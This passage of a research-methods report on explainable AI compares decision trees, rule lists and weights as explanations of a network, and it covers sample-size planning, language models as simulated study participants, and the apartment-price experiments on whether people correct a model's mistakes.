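People did clearly better with trees than with regressions on both questions. With networks, they did not do significantly better than chance on changed cases after correction for multiple tests. Some needed more than half an hour to work through a network, so displaying all of a model's calculations may not help people use it.

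An error in the survey affected only the trees, but it doesn't threaten the main result. For one of the four data sets, the survey ended early for anyone shown a tree with either of two particular cases. Each tree had eight cases, so two of the 32 are missing from the results. If the cases were equally common and everyone had answered the missing ones incorrectly, the trees' score on the first question would fall from 77% to about 72%, still well above the regressions' 64%.

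Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to get each output, to see whether the count could predict how difficult a model is for people. In their example of a tree, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32. Both fit a simple formula:

operations = 3 × number of tests + 2

Within trees, the operation count therefore measures path length, and accuracy fell as the count rose. There was no clear trend within the regressions or the neural networks. People did badly on models with more than 100 operations, but all of those were neural networks, so it is unclear whether the number of operations or the type of model was the cause. The count is also a poor way to compare formats, because checking whether 45 is more than 40 counts the same as multiplying −218 by 0.2.

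The clear win for trees and the good results for weights on wine came from different tasks. The earlier participants used each model for one case and a variation on it, and had to do exact arithmetic. Rawshan and colleagues' participants had 40 cases, feedback after each one and bars that let them avoid the arithmetic. Rawshan and colleagues also note that people need a few cases to learn to judge weights by the bars. A tree may therefore be better for someone who will see the explanation once, such as a refused applicant, while a loan officer who uses it every day has time to learn the weights.

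In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal found an advantage for weights. They tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data, with both forward and counterfactual questions. The five included LIME and Anchor, which both explain one output at a time. LIME fits a small set of weights that describes how the model behaves around a single case. Anchor gives a rule, a few conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same output. Most of the explanations did not clearly help. LIME helped people predict models that classified tabular data, and a method that explains outputs through typical examples helped with counterfactual questions. Anchor's rules did not clearly help with either.

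The study in which Anchor rules showed no clear benefit is weak evidence against a surrogate tree. An Anchor rule covers only cases that meet its conditions, so it may not help the reader predict the next case, whereas a tree gives an output for every case. Rawshan and colleagues also report that, in the study that introduced Anchor, its rules made some forward simulation tasks easier and people's predictions more precise. These conflicting results are a good reason to run a pilot before relying on either study.

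### Trees compared with rule lists and sets

If the researcher has decided against weights, the choice is between a tree and written rules. Bastani and colleagues compared the two as surrogates of black-box models. In their study, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered five questions about a diabetes model and three about a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They could skip any question they couldn't answer within a minute or two.

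For diabetes, the students used a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list, written like a computer program. They answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02). The largest reported difference was on a question about which part of the model applied to patients taking arthritis medication. Only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for these patients, and 65% of the students recognized this, whereas 91% answered the matching question about the tree correctly. All the students were used to programming, so people who have never programmed would probably find the list even harder.

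A feature that appears more than once in a rule list causes similar trouble. In the diabetes list, age appeared in the first rule and again in the sixth. To relate the two, a reader has to work out which patients the four rules in between have already removed. In a tree, the path to the second age test shows which patients reach it.

For the cart, the study compared a 15-node tree with a rule set. The students did at least as well with the tree, but the difference was not significant. In one question, they had to say whether the controller's action depended on the cart's position, which in theory it shouldn't. Both formats showed that it did, so an engineer could have found this flaw with either one.

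The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of format. It used only one tree and one set of rules for each problem, so the tree may have done better because of its content. The researchers also adapted the questions and possible answers to each surrogate. For example, one question about the tree concerned patients over 50, while the rule-list version concerned patients over 53. A cleaner test would present the same decisions as a tree, a list and a set, as with the loan example, and ask identical questions, so that any difference in accuracy would come from the format.

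### Why preference is a poor guide

Several studies suggest that choosing the explanation format readers like best can leave them with a less useful one. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) had 231 participants predict how an AI agent would behave. Participants predicted its behavior better with a decision tree than with text, but they preferred text.

*Features of Explainability* (2022) reports a milder version of the same problem. In the study, 127 participants predicted the decisions of a simple AI system after seeing causal explanations, which give the reason for an output, or counterfactual ones, which give a change that would have led to a different output. Participants predicted better with counterfactual explanations than with descriptions that had no explanation, but no better than with causal explanations. They still found the counterfactual ones more satisfying and trusted them more.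 In Hase and Bansal's experiments, too, ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped.

The preference for text may extend to other kinds of explanation. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, studied explanations that show how much each feature contributes to a tool's estimate of cancer risk. The study found signs that people preferred text to charts, but no evidence that either format gave them a better objective understanding.

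An experiment published at the 2025 conference on computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) varied the kind of explanation independently of how it was displayed. Its 280 online participants judged people's risk of obesity or reoffending with help from a neural network. Depending on their group, they saw a rule, feature weights, a counterfactual explanation or no explanation. Each kind of explanation appeared as a chart for some participants and as text for others. Participants then picked out the features the network had used.

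In the obesity task, people given rules were the most precise, with about 90% of the features they picked appearing in the explanation. People given counterfactual explanations did little better than those given no explanation. For rules and weights, text helped people find more of the features in the explanation, but charts raised their confidence in their answers more. How well people felt they understood the network did not correlate with how well they picked out the features.

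The scoring method limits what these results show about rules. Participants got credit for choosing the features named in the explanation, so those shown a rule only had to copy its conditions. Someone could do that perfectly and still be unable to predict the network's next output. A counterfactual explanation names only the features that would have to change, so a person who also picked another feature the network used would lose marks. The results support rules as a clear way to tell people which features mattered in one case, but provide little evidence about how well people understand the network as a whole.

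Ratings can still help researchers choose between formats that people use equally well, since staff are more likely to keep using a display they like. They can also show that people dislike a useful format. If loan officers predict best from a tree but would rather read text, the researcher could add a sentence describing the highlighted path and test whether officers still predict as well as they did with the tree alone.

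### Matching the format to its use

The best format depends on the network, the task and whether people can see the explanation while they work.

| Situation | Format to try first | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A feature's effect depends on other features | Tree | Rawshan and colleagues, mushrooms |
| Each feature has a steady effect of its own | Weights | Rawshan and colleagues, wine |
| People use the explanation once, without practice | Tree | Slack and colleagues |
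| People practise with feedback, then work from memory | Weights, if the features have steady effects | Rawshan and colleagues, wine |
| People need to know which cases a rule applies to | Tree rather than rule list | Bastani and colleagues |
| People need to know what would change the output | Whichever surrogate matches the network on changed cases | Rawshan and colleagues, simulated answers |

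The researcher can check the first two conditions before recruiting anyone. To find out whether the effect of debts depends on income, run the network on four versions of the same applicant and calculate

interaction = [*f*(high income, high debts) − *f*(high income, low debts)] − [*f*(low income, high debts) − *f*(low income, low debts)]

where *f* is the network's score before it becomes a probability or a decision. Suppose that higher debts lower the score by 2.0 for people with a high income and by only 0.1 for people with a low one. The interaction is −2.0 − (−0.1) = −1.9, and no single weight for debts can describe both groups. If the interaction is close to zero for most applicants and most pairs of features, weights become a reasonable choice. The researcher should also check that each feature's effect is steady. If debts make no difference up to 40% of income and then suddenly matter,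 a tree can show the threshold and a weight can't.

When the conditions favor different formats, the researcher may be able to change one of them. For example, a tree suits a network with strong interactions, but people forget trees. On mushrooms, people who had to remember the tree scored 63.9%, slightly less than the 65.6% scored by people who could see the weights. The simplest solution is to keep the tree on the screen. If that is impossible, a very short tree and thorough training can work, as they did in Keller and colleagues' checkpoint experiment.

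The evidence for rule sets is more limited. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec found that people did better with sets than with lists, but Bastani and colleagues compared a set with a tree and got inconclusive results. Sets are worth including in a pilot when readers mainly want the reasons for one output, such as approval, because each rule can then be read on its own.

A pilot with four groups can settle most of these questions. Two groups would see a tree and two would see weights, with the explanation either visible throughout or hidden after practice. All four should get the same cases and feedback. A fifth group should get the feedback without any explanation, to show how much people learn from the network's outputs alone. The pilot should draw its cases at random from those the network will face in use, so that the results reflect how closely each format copies the network. A separate test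 should measure reliance, since people may predict a model equally well whether it is shown as logic or as a score and still differ in how readily they follow it.

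## Choosing participants and sample size, and using simulated users

A decision tree that helps one group can slow another down, so the choice of participants can change a study's result. Researchers also need enough people and enough cases to tell a real effect from chance. Language models can now simulate participants and supply thousands of answers cheaply, but it is doubtful how much researchers can learn about people from them.

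### Who should take part

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers on appropriate reliance, 20 of which recruited lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The samples were large, averaging about 309 people, but 45% of the studies used tasks that had little to do with the participants' expertise.

Crowd workers are a good choice for testing whether the general public can read a tree, which matters if a bank wants to show it to refused applicants. Testing whether the tree helps loan officers catch the network's errors requires participants with some knowledge of lending, so crowd workers are a poor choice for that. If crowd workers miss the errors, researchers can't tell whether the tree is useless or the workers don't know how to recognize a good borrower.

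Students are easy to recruit but often know more about AI than the eventual users. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied 28 student volunteers, 18 of whom chose the highest level of familiarity with language models. Such participants may predict a model well from experience. Data scientists already know how to read trees, and in Piltaver and colleagues' survey they outscored students on the harder questions. They are the right participants for testing a tree that data scientists will use to debug the network, but not for testing one meant for loan officers.

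A bank may be able to spare only a few dozen loan officers for a study. One sensible compromise is to use crowd workers to improve the layout and the questions, and save the officers for testing decisions.

### When experts do worse with an explanation

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) compared novices and experts at the video game Minecraft. Each person had to complete a house with a software agent that gathered materials and made tools, but only the person could build. Two decision trees with four leaves each controlled the agent. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other chose the agent's next action. These trees were the agent's program, so the experiments tested a transparent model, not a surrogate.

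In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the tree with the current path highlighted. The game stopped every two minutes so they could answer questions. The tree helped them understand how the agent made decisions and predict what it would do next, including under changed circumstances. The phrase clearly helped only with understanding.

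The second experiment measured how quickly people finished the house. All 30 participants first built it alone, then once under each condition. Their solo times fell into two clusters, which Paleja and colleagues labelled novices (13 people) and experts (17).

| | Short phrase | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Faster than with no explanation | No clear benefit, and slower than with the phrase |
| Experts | Slower with explanations than without (both kinds combined) | |

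Experts were also slower when the display covered both of the agent's trees than when it covered only the one that chose actions. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative agent, so reading about it took more time than it saved. Participants as a whole still rated the agent more intelligent when they saw its tree than when they saw no explanation.

The evidence for a difference between novices and experts is fairly weak. Paleja and colleagues formed the groups after looking at the data, and the slowdown among experts only just reached statistical significance. Even the "novices" had at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, which the study required of all participants.

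"Expert" also means different things in different studies. Piltaver and colleagues' experts knew about trees, while Paleja and colleagues' experts knew the task. An expert loan officer may never have seen a decision tree, so it is best to measure the two skills separately before the experiment, with a few practice loans and a few questions about an unrelated tree.

Computing experience may matter for the choice of format too. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, found that crowd workers overall predicted a simulated self-driving car's behavior best from a decision tree, but those with little computing experience gained more from simplified text. These results are hard to reconcile, because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience. They are a good reason to record participants' experience,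 but they don't justify choosing text for beginners.

### Comparing people with themselves or with others

In a within-person comparison, like the one in Minecraft, each participant experiences every condition. This takes fewer people, because a participant's general ability affects all of their scores and largely cancels out. The drawback is that what participants learn from a tree in one condition can affect their scores in later ones.

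Paleja and colleagues told players they would meet three different agents, but all three ran the same program. Someone who studied the tree in the first game could use that knowledge in a later game where the tree wasn't shown. The order of conditions was random, which spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly across conditions but doesn't remove this carry-over. If carry-over occurred, it made the tree look less useful than it was.

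Tambwekar and Gombolay compared explanation formats by giving each participant only one. Everyone predicted the car's moves in four video clips without an explanation, then in the same four clips with one, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the clips twice. Every group had the same practice, so this does not undermine the comparison between formats. To measure how much the explanations helped, however, the study would have needed a group that repeated the clips without any.

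A between-person comparison is safer when the study has a single network and its tree. If there are too few loan officers for that, the researcher can use two networks, each with its own tree, and show half the officers only the first network's tree and the other half only the second's.

### Checks, exclusions and easy tasks

A comprehension check shows whether participants understood the instructions. If researchers drop everyone who fails, as in the rule-set experiments where fewer than half of the recruits remained, the results describe only able readers and may not apply to the rest of the bank's staff.

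Exclusions can create a false effect. Suppose that half of all recruits are careful and predict the network's output correctly 80% of the time, the rest do so 60% of the time, and the tree makes no difference to anyone. If only the tree group has to pass a test, and only careful people pass, that group will average 80% and the comparison group 70%. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same test before assigning them to groups, or by teaching people until they pass. Paleja and colleagues added questions on reading trees to the tutorial for the tree condition. This was less risky in their design because the same people took part in every condition.

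Tasks that are too easy cause a different problem, called a ceiling effect. If people already get 96% of questions right, even a tree that halves their mistakes raises their score by only two points. Detecting that difference takes about 1,140 people per group if each person answers one question. Researchers should therefore use a pilot to find questions that people get right perhaps 60% to 80% of the time. The questions still have to resemble real work, because a tree that helps only with contrived puzzles is useless to the bank.

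Testing many measures or subgroups also makes false positives more likely. With five independent measures and a 5% threshold for each, there is a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result even if the tree has no effect. Researchers usually guard against this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the main hypothesis, measure, exclusions, sample size and analysis before collecting data. The plan should also define any subgroups. Paleja and colleagues' result would be more convincing if they had decided in advance how to separate novices from experts.

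### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 60% of people predict the network correctly without the tree, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 70%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each person gives one answer, the number needed per group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

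Here p₁ = 0.70, p₂ = 0.60 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives (1.322 + 0.564)² / 0.01, or about 356 people per group. Detecting a rise of five points, from 65% to 70%, would take about 1,380 per group.

Most studies ask each person many questions, which reduces the number of people but not in proportion. Someone who misunderstands the tree will get many questions wrong, so their twentieth answer adds less information than a new person's first. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. With *m* answers each,

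people per group = 356 × (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ) / *m*

| Answers per person | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 356 | 356 |
| 5 | 86 | 100 | 129 |
| 10 | 52 | 68 | 100 |
| 20 | 35 | 52 | 86 |
| 40 | 27 | 44 | 79 |

Going from 20 questions to 40 doubles the work for each participant but reduces the number of participants needed by only a few. A pilot can provide a rough estimate of ρ, and it is wise to plan for a higher value.

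With ρ at 0.10, a between-person study with 20 answers per person needs 104 people in total. A within-person study with ten answers per person in each condition needs about 33, if the tree helps everyone equally and nothing carries over from one condition to the next. Those are big assumptions, but the smaller sample makes the within-person design tempting when participants are scarce.

The analysis also has to allow for repeated answers. Treating 52 people's 1,040 answers as if they came from 1,040 people would, at ρ = 0.10, raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 25%. Researchers therefore use mixed-effects models, such as

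log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of the tree + person + case

The "person" term allows some people to be better than others, and the "case" term allows some applications to be harder. The model estimates how much people and cases vary and accounts for this variation in the uncertainty of the tree's effect. It should also let that effect differ between cases, because a tree may explain some outputs well and others badly.

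### Planning enough cases where the model is wrong

Error correction is harder to study because only the cases where the model is wrong count. By the same formula, a study needs 356 people per group to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in *k*, the share of wrong outputs that people override, if each person sees one error. At ρ = 0.10, it needs 196 per group if each person sees two errors and 89 if each sees six.

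The other problem with using one or two errors is that the result depends on which errors the researcher picks, because the tree may make some errors obvious and not show others at all. Suppose the tree's effect on *k* varies between errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. With two errors, the average effect has a standard error of at least 14 points, however many people take part. With 60 errors, that minimum falls below 3 points.

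Showing each person 60 errors would make the network look very unreliable, and people would start to override it whether or not they had the tree. A better design gives different people different errors. In the example with 1,000 applications, the bank's network made 100 mistakes. The researcher could pick 60 of them and give each officer six, mixed at random with 54 correct outputs. Each officer would see errors at the true rate of 10%, while the study would cover all 60 mistakes. At half a minute per application, the session would last 30 minutes. Participants should not learn the right answers during the session, or their trust will depend on when the first mistake appears.

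The alternative is to use a weak model. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the US law school admission test with help from a model that was right only 60% of the time. Even with the most helpful of the four kinds of support, an explanation written by a language model, people recovered from only 47.5% of the wrong answers. A weak model makes plenty of errors to study, but people may be more alert with it than with one that is right 90% of the time.

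If the real model errs in only 2% of cases, showing participants six errors would take 300 cases, so the researcher will have to include a higher proportion of errors than people would meet at work. Participants should know how accurate the model is on these test cases. The researcher can calculate overall accuracy from *h*, *k* and the real error rate, but should acknowledge that people may be less vigilant when errors are rare.

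### When participants use chatbots

Some crowd workers already use language models to answer studies. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of these AI-assisted submissions. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers with a fixed format, which Prolific's detector does not screen.

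AI use may be much more common on other platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found, in surveys with 250 people, that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Countermeasures such as disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. A chatbot can easily trace a small tree, so its answers would make the tree look easier for people to read than it is. Repeating the older Mechanical Turk experiments there now could therefore give misleading results.

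### Replacing participants with language models

Some researchers use language models as participants. The language model receives the explanation and predicts what another model will do, as a person would in forward simulation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested whether such simulators use the explanation.

Four language models with up to 15 billion parameters simulated users by predicting the outputs of text classifiers, such as the occupation a classifier would assign to a biography. In each round, the language model could see 20 examples with the classifier's outputs and then had to predict the outputs for 20 more. The explanations were lists of concepts, weights for individual words, or written reasons. Half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, so a language model that always predicted the correct label would score 50%.

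| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations | Over 70% correct on several data sets |
| The same prompt with and without the explanation | Concepts usually added 1 to 3 points in three simulators; explanations tended to lower the fourth's scores |
| Predictions compared across different prompts | 77% to 90% identical |
| Class names replaced with labels such as "Class 1" | A fake explanation that only named the hidden class beat every real one |

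The simulators seem to have mostly solved the classification task themselves. A simulator that scores 70% without any information about the classifier must be reproducing at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts are hard for both. On film reviews, the simulators matched the true answers over 90% of the time with the simplest prompt, but matched the classifier's answers only about half the time. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

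Hiding the class names was meant to stop this, but it meant explanations could score higher by revealing the names. The fake explanation scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation when the names were hidden, but only 0.2 points higher when they were visible. A tree could also reveal class names. If a test labels mushrooms "Type 1" and "Type 2", a branch on foul smell may reveal which type is poisonous.

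The study did not test trees, larger simulators or models that reason before answering. A stronger model might follow a tree perfectly, which would make it a poor substitute for people who misread or forget trees. The CoXAM model avoids this problem by simulating human memory and shortcuts, but fitting it first required people's answers.

### What simulated users can screen

Simulated users do better at ranking explanations than at predicting people's scores. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) had 14 language models redo adapted versions of five human studies. The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. However, three of the studies ranked only three conditions, and a random order of three has a 50% chance of scoring 0.5 or more. One of those three studies compared ways of helping healthcare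 professionals improve a model, including a display with surrogate rules. Its average correlation was 0.57. On a text task, the language models did so well without help that explanations could do little to improve their scores.

The evidence for using simulated users is worse when the study measures reliance. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared simulated users with published data on how often people would use an AI's answer instead of looking it up. In the main comparison, the best simulator's rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subject areas, such as law and mathematics, were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no differences would have been off by 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

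Simulators also tend to find effects that people don't show. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider simulation useful for exploring ideas and choosing designs, but unsuitable on its own for confirming a hypothesis.

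One good use of simulated participants is finding faults in the study itself. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs a draft study on 50 simulated participants and searches their reasoning for different interpretations of the same question. The simulated answers don't have to match real ones for this to work, because the researcher can judge whether a question is ambiguous. In a surrogate study, the researcher can also have a language model answer the prediction questions without seeing the tree. If it scores well, the questions may be testing general knowledge, and the researcher can replace them before paying participants.

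Researchers can also use simulated answers to make a human study more precise, by correcting the simulation with human data (statistical calibration). Suppose simulated users predict the network's output correctly in 80% of 2,000 trials. On 200 trials that real people also completed, the people scored 66% and the simulation 78%. The simplest correction subtracts this 12-point gap from 80%, giving an estimate of 68%. How much precision this adds depends on how closely the simulation follows people's answers. The 200 human trials have to come from the people the study is about, who in the bank's case are its loan officers.

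## Testing whether people catch the model's mistakes

The four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, published in final form in 2021, are the most careful tests of whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes. They used a linear regression rather than a surrogate tree or set of rules, but the design would work just as well with a tree.

### How the experiments worked

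The researchers asked people on Mechanical Turk to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the distance to the subway. Most participants also had a model to help them. It used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Each participant with a model saw only one of these four versions.

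With one exception, all participants who had a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The researchers gave the two regressions the same intercept and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, then chose apartments for which the two predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model was displayed.

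### Why the model overprices a three-bathroom apartment

Most of the apartments were typical, but the researchers included a few for which the model's price was far too high. The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One of the unusual apartments had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Its price was therefore

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

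which participants saw as $1.5 million. With a single bathroom, the same apartment would cost $816,000, so the model adds $700,000 for two bathrooms that make the home no larger. It gives almost the same price, $1.58 million, to an apartment with two bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet.

The coefficient works for ordinary apartments, probably because extra bathrooms usually come with more bedrooms and other signs of an expensive home. In a 726-square-foot apartment, two more bathrooms take space away from the other rooms, but the formula still adds $350,000 for each one.

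To catch the mistake, a reader has to notice the three bathrooms, compare them with the single bedroom and the small floor area, and realise that the usual value of a bathroom doesn't apply. Seeing the coefficients helps only with the last step. A reader who hasn't noticed the odd layout may find $350,000 per bathroom reasonable.

The researchers invented this apartment, so it had no true price, and they measured only how far people's estimates were from the model's (the deviation). Another unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. It was the only apartment for which the two models gave different predictions.

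### Experiments 1 and 2: less correction with visible coefficients

Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants, including 252 who had no model. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. In the test, they saw ten typical apartments and then the two unusual ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The averages for the typical apartments were:

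| Display | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Deviation from the model | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
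| No model | | | $331,000 |

People were best at guessing the predictions of the two-feature model with visible coefficients, as the researchers had expected in their preregistration. The researchers had also expected people to follow this model more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, but there was no significant difference. Following the two-feature model more closely would have made people's estimates more accurate, since it was off by about $178,000 on average on the same ten apartments, much less than any group of participants.

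For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003). The effect was small, about 0.19 standard deviations when calculated from the published test statistic. The average estimates in the four groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The researchers' intuition had been that visible coefficients would help, but they preregistered only that the groups would differ, not in which direction.

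For the real two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates deviated from the model's, but people who saw the coefficients made larger errors in estimating the real price (p < 0.001). The two measures may disagree because deviation ignores direction, so it also counts estimates above the model's inflated price. People without a model made smaller errors on this apartment than people with one.

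Experiment 2 tested whether New York's high prices had confused people. The researchers divided the prices by ten and recruited 750 new participants. This time they preregistered a direction, predicting that people who saw the coefficients would correct the model less. The results confirmed this for the three-bathroom apartment (p < 0.001) but not for the two-bathroom one (p = 0.07). Experiment 2 is stronger evidence than Experiment 1 because the researchers specified the direction in advance and tested it on new people. The effect was also larger, at about 0.34 standard deviations.

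### Experiment 3: estimates before seeing the model

The 999 people in experiment 3 estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before they learned about the model. They then went through the apartments again, and for each one they saw their earlier estimate and the model's prediction, then gave a final answer. They did not have to guess what the model would predict.

The disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. On the three-bathroom apartment, the difference in deviation was about 0.01 standard deviations (p = 0.85). The four main groups had 802 people, enough to show that this result clearly differs from the effect in experiment 2. The effect in experiment 1 was so small that the difference between it and this result could be due to chance.

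The researchers also used this experiment to measure weight of advice, which is how far people move toward the model's prediction after seeing it, as a share of the distance from their initial estimate. The preregistered comparison, again between the two-feature model with visible coefficients (0.64) and the eight-feature model with hidden ones (0.60), found no significant difference. But these models differ in both the number of features and whether coefficients are visible. Statistical tables in an earlier version of the paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues separate the two factors, and they show that people who saw coefficients gave the model's advice significantly more weight overall (p = 0.001). In experiment 1, however, visible coefficients slightly increased people's deviation from the model on typical apartments (p = 0.02). It is therefore safer to say that the experiments found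 no consistent effect on how closely people follow a model than that they found no effect.

In a small pilot for this experiment, people gave a first estimate for each apartment and then saw the model before moving on to the next. Those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients soon began to make first estimates close to its predictions, probably because they had learned the value of a bathroom from earlier apartments. Studies of surrogates that collect first answers should therefore collect them all before showing the tree, or some of the supposedly independent answers will come from the tree.

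### Experiment 4: a warning about the unusual apartments

Experiment 4 had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. The researchers no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction, and they did not ask for first estimates. Above each unusual apartment, half the participants saw a warning that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and a request to take this into account. The researchers reused the earlier three-bathroom apartment and added an even stranger one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 350 square feet.

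| Average estimate | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Coefficients hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Coefficients hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

As before, people who saw the coefficients but no warning corrected the model less, by about $110,000 on each apartment (p < 0.001 for both). Among people who saw the warning, the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers had preregistered all these comparisons without specifying a direction. They switched to signed differences, so only estimates below the model's price counted as corrections.

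The warning clearly closed the gap for the 726-square-foot apartment. The evidence for the 350-square-foot one is weaker, because a gap of $50,000 remained and a rough calculation from the published means and test statistics shows that the fall from $110,000 could easily be due to chance.

Even people who saw the warning may not have corrected the model enough. Their average estimate for the larger apartment was $1.27 million, almost twice the price of the real two-bathroom apartment. The warning also appeared on exactly the apartments for which the researchers knew the model was badly wrong, an advantage no real system would have.

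### Overload, anchoring and persuasion

After experiment 3, the researchers proposed two reasons for the difference between the experiments. Visible coefficients might cause *information overload*, where too much detail on the screen keeps people from noticing the odd layout. People might also *anchor* on a number they see, so their final estimate stays too close to it. The effects on the three-bathroom apartment are the main evidence for judging these explanations.

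| Experiment | Earlier number still on screen | Reduction in correction with visible coefficients (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess at the model's prediction | 0.19 |
| 2 | Guess at the model's prediction | 0.34 |
| 3 | Own first estimate | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | None | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | None | 0.00 |

Anchoring is consistent with the results of the first three experiments. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients could accurately guess its inflated price, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see the coefficients guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, and anchoring on that wrong guess then helped their own estimates. In experiment 3, where the effect disappeared, everyone's anchor was an estimate they had made before seeing any model. But the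 effect returned in experiment 4, where nobody made a guess. Anchoring on the guess may therefore have contributed to the earlier results, but it can't fully explain the effect.

Information overload is consistent with the results of all four experiments. In experiment 3, people had already looked at each apartment without the distraction of a model, and in experiment 4, the warning pointed out what they had missed. But eight coefficients should overload people more than two, and the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on correction. The short display in experiment 4 also made people worse at correcting the model, even though it had only two coefficients and an intercept.

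The researchers later reanalyzed the data from experiments 1 and 2 for more evidence of overload. People with eight visible coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, deviated most from them on typical apartments and made the largest errors in estimating prices. But these analyses were not preregistered, and the differences in price error were small. And these people followed the model less on typical apartments, whereas the main puzzle is why they followed it more on the strange one.

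Persuasion is a third possibility. A participant may notice the three bathrooms and question the high price, but then accept it because the screen shows that each bathroom is worth $350,000. Making an independent estimate first or reading a warning could also weaken this effect, so the experiments can't separate it from overload. The researchers acknowledge that they did not track how people reached their answers. A future study could hide the screen after the final estimate and ask how many bedrooms and bathrooms the apartment had. Overloaded participants would often not know, while persuaded participants would remember and still defend the price.

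All four experiments also test only one kind of mistake, in which the model overvalues bathrooms in small apartments. The thousands of participants make the result for that mistake precise, but the experiments can't show how people would respond to other mistakes.

### What carries over to trees and rules

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list decision trees and rule lists among the models that still need testing. A tree might overload readers less than a regression, because they need to follow only one path, while a regression shows every coefficient for every case. But the regression in experiment 4 was about as short as a path with three tests, so a short path may not prevent overload either.

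People can also miss a mistake because the path leaves out the relevant feature. In the invented loan tree, an applicant with an income of 45,000 and low debts reaches "approve" after two tests. The tree tests loan size only for people who earn less than 40,000. If this applicant asks to borrow 900,000, an officer who follows the path will find income and debts in order and may never look at the amount.

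A tree for apartment prices could have the same problem. If one leaf covers every apartment with three or more bathrooms, and nearly all of these are large, the small apartment gets the price of a large one. The path to that leaf includes neither the number of bedrooms nor the floor area. A rule such as "if there are at least three bathrooms, predict $2 million" also omits them, but looks complete because it is a full sentence.

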